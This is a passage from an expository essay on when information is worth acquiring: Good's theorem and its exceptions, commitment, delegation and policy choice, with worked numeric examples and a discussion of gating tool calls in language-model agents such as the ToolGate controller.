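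The second mistake is to treat effort as the only reason not to look up the fact about the indulgence. When the agent's budget grows and a point of effort no longer matters, the agent looks up the fact and loses 4. Higher stakes increase the loss, but to this agent they would seem another reason to look. Experience may not correct the mistake, because tomorrow's self values the fact at +4 and, if it reviews the decision, will conclude that looking was a good idea.

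The agent can avoid both mistakes by storing the amount it deducts for attention next to the score. A deduction of 1 can't by itself explain a score of −5. Adding the deduction back gives −5 + 1 = −4 for the fact and −5 + 25 = 20 for the report.

### A procedure for reviewing refusals

The table applies a five-step procedure to the two items. The first two steps are standard in health economics. The other three are inferences from Good's theorem and its exceptions, not an established method.

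| Step | Report on the risky act | Fact about the indulgence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the gross value, with the price set to zero | 20 | −4 |
| 2. Subtract the price | −5 | −5 |
| 3. If the gross value is negative, look for the failed premise | Not needed | Tomorrow's self has different priorities |
| 4. Record the reason for refusing | Too expensive | Harmful without a commitment |
| 5. State what would reopen the decision | A price below 20, or stakes more than 25% higher | A way to bind tomorrow's self, or a chance of severe harm below one in three |

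A larger budget should reopen only the refusals recorded as too expensive.

In the first step, the agent should imagine receiving the content as a single line that takes no effort to read, so that the estimate excludes any accuracy lost from having too much to read. The estimate should also reflect the choices the agent expects to make after reading and the reactions it expects from others. If the agent assumes that it will choose perfectly and that nobody will react, the estimate can be negative only by error.

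Strauss and colleagues propose a robot memory system that defines the value of a memory by the best action the robot could take with it. They prove that, under this definition, more information never lowers the expected value. The method would therefore miss a memory that did harm by distracting the robot.

Asking a language model to estimate whether information is worth getting can make its results worse. When Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B judge whether each tool call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question instead of 2.73, and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%. A safer method is to compare results with and without the information, although this takes many trials.

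The third step is necessary because a few trials can make useful information look harmful. An agent that follows the 80% report gains 100 in 32% of cases, loses 100 in 12%, and gets nothing in the rest. After ten trials, its total has about a one-in-ten chance of being below zero, even though the report is worth an average of 20 per trial. After 100 trials, the chance is less than one in a thousand. An agent that gets a negative estimate but can't find a failed premise should run more trials before recording the item as harmful.

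Estimation errors can also hide harm. Strauss and colleagues warn that taking the highest of several noisy estimates biases the result upwards. An agent with good reason to expect harm, such as knowing that a rival is watching, shouldn't dismiss that risk because of a slightly positive estimate.

Trimmer and colleagues list four reasons why natural selection might favour ignoring easily obtained data: the resources needed to gather them, the resources needed to store and process them, faulty processing, and the signal that acquiring them sends to others. The resources should be subtracted from the data's gross value. Faulty processing and signalling can make the gross value itself negative, so they are good places to start looking for a failed premise.

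### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the full report takes too much attention to read, a summary may solve the problem. A summary that is right 70% of the time has a gross value of 10, so it is worth reading if that takes attention valued at 3. Storing the result also helps. If the agent can take the same gamble twice, it can use one reading of the full report for both decisions, for a net value of 40 − 25 = 15.

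However, stored information can go out of date. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fresh draw with the original odds has replaced the reported outcome. Following the stored verdict is then worth only 5.6. If that chance is above 69%, an agent that automatically follows the verdict does worse than one with no report. According to Trimmer and colleagues, an agent has good reason to stay ignorant if it can't help using outdated data. Storing information to save attention can therefore harm the agent.

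Lowering the price of information doesn't help when the information is already harmful. Trimmer and colleagues report that randomised studies of the blood test used to screen men for prostate cancer had not shown a reduction in total deaths after ten years. Meanwhile, many men suffered incontinence or impotence from treatment after a positive result. If so, a cheaper test would only cause more of this harm, but changing what doctors do after a positive result might prevent it.

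Commitment is the remedy when the agent expects to choose badly later, as in Carrillo and Mariotti's model of successive selves. Sometimes restricting how the agent uses the information is enough. Trimmer and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know how much education raises wages. If both education and wages affect people's hobbies, adjusting for hobbies will distort the estimate, however much data the researcher has. Knowing everyone's hobbies does no harm as long as the researcher leaves them out of the calculation.

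Such a restriction protects against other people's reactions only if they can see and believe it. Learning in secret can help, as Neyman's result implies, but only if the others don't suspect that the agent has learned anything. A politician with a blind trust instead makes the ignorance public, so that voters needn't wonder whether a decision served the politician's own investments.

Delegation saves an agent attention, because it usually doesn't matter who does the reading. This doesn't help when other people respond to the delegate's knowledge as they would to the agent's. In Osborne's game, the column player gets 2 when neither player knows the state, and 0.3 when the row player knows that she knows it. Suppose she stays ignorant but hires someone who knows the state to play for her. The row player expects the delegate to use that knowledge, so he chooses Top and she still gets 0.3.

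She can do better by publicly binding the delegate. Suppose the delegate must play Left 60% of the time, at random, and may exploit the state the rest of the time. Bottom then gives the row player 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and Top gives him 1, so he chooses Bottom. She gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, more than she gets when nobody knows the state. With this commitment, the information is worth 0.4 to her instead of −1.7.

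### Making the act depend on the answer

The delegate's instructions are a *policy*, which fixes in advance how the act will depend on the facts. Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice to look before leaping with a rule about policies: you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely.

Suppose an agent must bet on heads or tails and can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. There are four policies: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. The first two were already available without conditioning on rain, so the best of the four is at least as good as the best of those two. This proof assumes only that the agent's preferences are consistent enough to give each act a score. The agent doesn't have to update correctly or obey independence.

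The agent never has to learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that can detect what a coin is made of and place the bet accordingly. But the possible answers must exclude one another and cover every case. An instruction to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive can't be carried out for a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is both.

The next table compares the policies for the two items. A "good" answer means that the verdict on the risky act is favourable or that the indulgence will do only mild harm.

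| Policy | Value for the risky act | Value for the indulgence |
|---|---|---|
| Act whatever the answer | −20 | −28 |
| Act only if the answer is good | 20 | −4 |
| Act only if the answer is bad | −40 | −24 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, an agent that looks first will act only if the answer is good. This is the best policy for the risky act, but for the indulgence it is worse than never acting. Looking is therefore worthwhile only when it leads the agent to follow the best policy. If a computer made the choice, the agent would tell it today never to indulge, and learning the fact would do no harm.

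Ahmed and Salow show that Good's advice follows from their rule under two further conditions. The observation must completely answer some question, and choosing after learning the answer must lead to the same result as choosing the best policy beforehand. The unmarked clock fails the first condition, because the things the onlooker might learn overlap. Allais's gambles fail the second. An agent that can set a policy in advance will take D whatever the answer, but one that hears part of the answer first may switch to C. The indulgence also fails the second, because the agent's priorities will be different tomorrow.

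When others react to the policy itself, applying the rule means evaluating each policy together with the reaction it would provoke, as with the 60% rule for the column player's delegate in Osborne's game. If she uses a computer that always exploits the state, and the row player knows it, she gets 0.3 again. The same approach favours paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case, because that policy makes a rescue much more likely. This extends Ahmed and Salow's argument, since their account of free observation excludes cases where looking affects the events on which success depends.

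Comparing policies can take a lot of computation. With two acts and ten possible answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. When Good's premises hold, the agent can avoid this by waiting for the answer and then choosing the best act, so it makes sense to compare whole policies only when a premise seems to have failed.

### When a net score is enough

A method that learns only a net score can still support this procedure if the penalty it subtracts is explicit, because the agent can add the penalty back. Liu and colleagues' ToolGate controller has no such explicit penalty, and its training doesn't distinguish calls that turn a right answer into a wrong one from calls that change nothing.

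Suppose two calls each have a 10% chance of correcting the answer. The first can't do any damage, but the second has a 30% chance of making a right answer wrong. Leaving aside the price of tokens, the first raises expected accuracy by 10 percentage points and the second lowers it by 20. A controller trained like ToolGate could give both the same score. If tokens became cheaper and someone lowered the score needed to make a call, both calls would go ahead.

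One solution would be to train two predictors, one for the chance that a call corrects an answer and one for the chance that it spoils it. Liu and colleagues already record both outcomes for each call, which provides the labels. By their figures, the average call brings an immediate gain of 1.9 percentage points, before accounting for the resources it uses. But these labels only compare the answers just before and after a call. The true value of a call is the chance of a right final answer if it goes ahead minus the chance if it doesn't, and a single run shows only one of these outcomes. Running both versions from the same point would show the difference, but would take more computation.

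*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) shows why it helps to measure gains and harms separately. It studies a tool that lets a model crop and enlarge part of an image. When Qwen2.5-VL trained without the tool, the harm from tool calls fell almost to zero, but so did the gain, mainly because the model had stopped making calls. Training with the tool reduced the harm but kept some of the gain. Adding a small bonus for right answers that used the tool increased both the gain and the harm. A net figure could hide these differences, since a model that makes no calls scores the same as one whose calls help and harm equally often.

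There is still a good case for using the net score alone, since it is all the agent needs for the current decision and can be much easier to learn. ToolGate achieved its savings with only a small classifier that reads a text record of the agent's work. Even a version given only the name of the tool the agent proposed to use reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the full version and 70.8% with no controller. If prices change, someone can retrain the classifier, provided the agent still makes enough calls to supply new examples.

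Recording reasons also takes effort, which may outweigh the benefit. Suppose recording why the agent refused the 80% report uses 1 point, and the report's price has a 5% chance of later falling to 10. For a single later decision, the record would be worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent should keep only the score. If the agent will face the same kind of gamble a hundred times after the price falls, the record is worth 50.
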